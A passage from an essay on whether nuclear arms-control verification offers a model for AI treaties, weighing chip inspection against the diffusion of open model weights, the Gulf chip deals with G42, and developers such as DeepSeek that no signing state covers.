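In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) makes the best case for comparing AI agreements with nuclear ones. He reviewed how governments had checked three kinds of nuclear agreement and concluded that verification for AI that needs thousands of specialized chips could become about as hard as problems nuclear inspectors had already managed. For that to happen, engineers would need affordable ways to inspect hardware without exposing secrets, and governments would need to start an incomplete system early and fill the gaps when they had the political will. The Nuclear Suppliers Group is a precedent for starting with an incomplete system, since it did not require full safeguards until 1992.

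Critics object to comparing AI with a nuclear bomb. Ding and Dafoe, in *Engines of Power*, compare it to electricity, which changed warfare slowly and in many ways, and most helped armies whose countries had a strong electrical industry. Nobody could have written a treaty against the military use of electricity. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, argue against trying to limit AI to a few actors. The knowledge is already widespread and the cost of training a given model keeps falling, so restrictions would have to apply everywhere and get tighter each year. They prefer to work on defenses that are effective no matter who has the model.

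Each side is right about a different part of the technology. Baker's argument depends on large numbers of scarce chips, and the nuclear comparison works well for these because they come from few factories, inspectors can count them, and buyers need more. The critics' argument is strongest for models and know-how, which spread more like a physicist's knowledge of bomb design than like plutonium. Falling costs also weaken the comparison for chips. A bomb needs a minimum amount of plutonium, but there is no known minimum number of chips for a dangerous model, so a limit that was safe when inspections began could be far too high a few years later.

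Some supporters of the Gulf sales would reject both views, because they want more AI abroad as long as it runs on American chips. They see a sales network as a better model than a nonproliferation treaty. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* argues that the deals, despite their security risks, offer a chance to align Gulf technology with American goals.

### Developers with no state to sign for them

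The nuclear promises came from the governments of Israel and India, which could answer for every reactor and laboratory on their territory. In the Gulf deals, the promises about chips come largely from companies. Washington could punish G42 for breaking its terms, but it is not clear what the Emirati state has promised to do if that happens. The unusual demand that G42 become American would address this problem by bringing the company itself under American law. Nobody could have proposed that for Israel's reactor at Dimona.

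That answer doesn't help with a developer that wants nothing from Washington or already has what it needs. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, publishes the weights of its models for anyone to download. The main American threat against such a company is a blacklist that cuts it off from American goods. According to Zawya's *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek*, officials had held off listing DeepSeek and more than 100 other firms they considered security risks, and the list had gone without an update for the longest period in over a decade.

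China could in principle sign an agreement that covered DeepSeek, just as members of the NPT are responsible for their own citizens. The agreement would apply to the company's next model, but not to people in other countries who have already downloaded the last one. If a small group of volunteers improved that model and published the result under false names, they would have no government to negotiate for them. They would still need chips, but perhaps few enough to rent for a week with a credit card.
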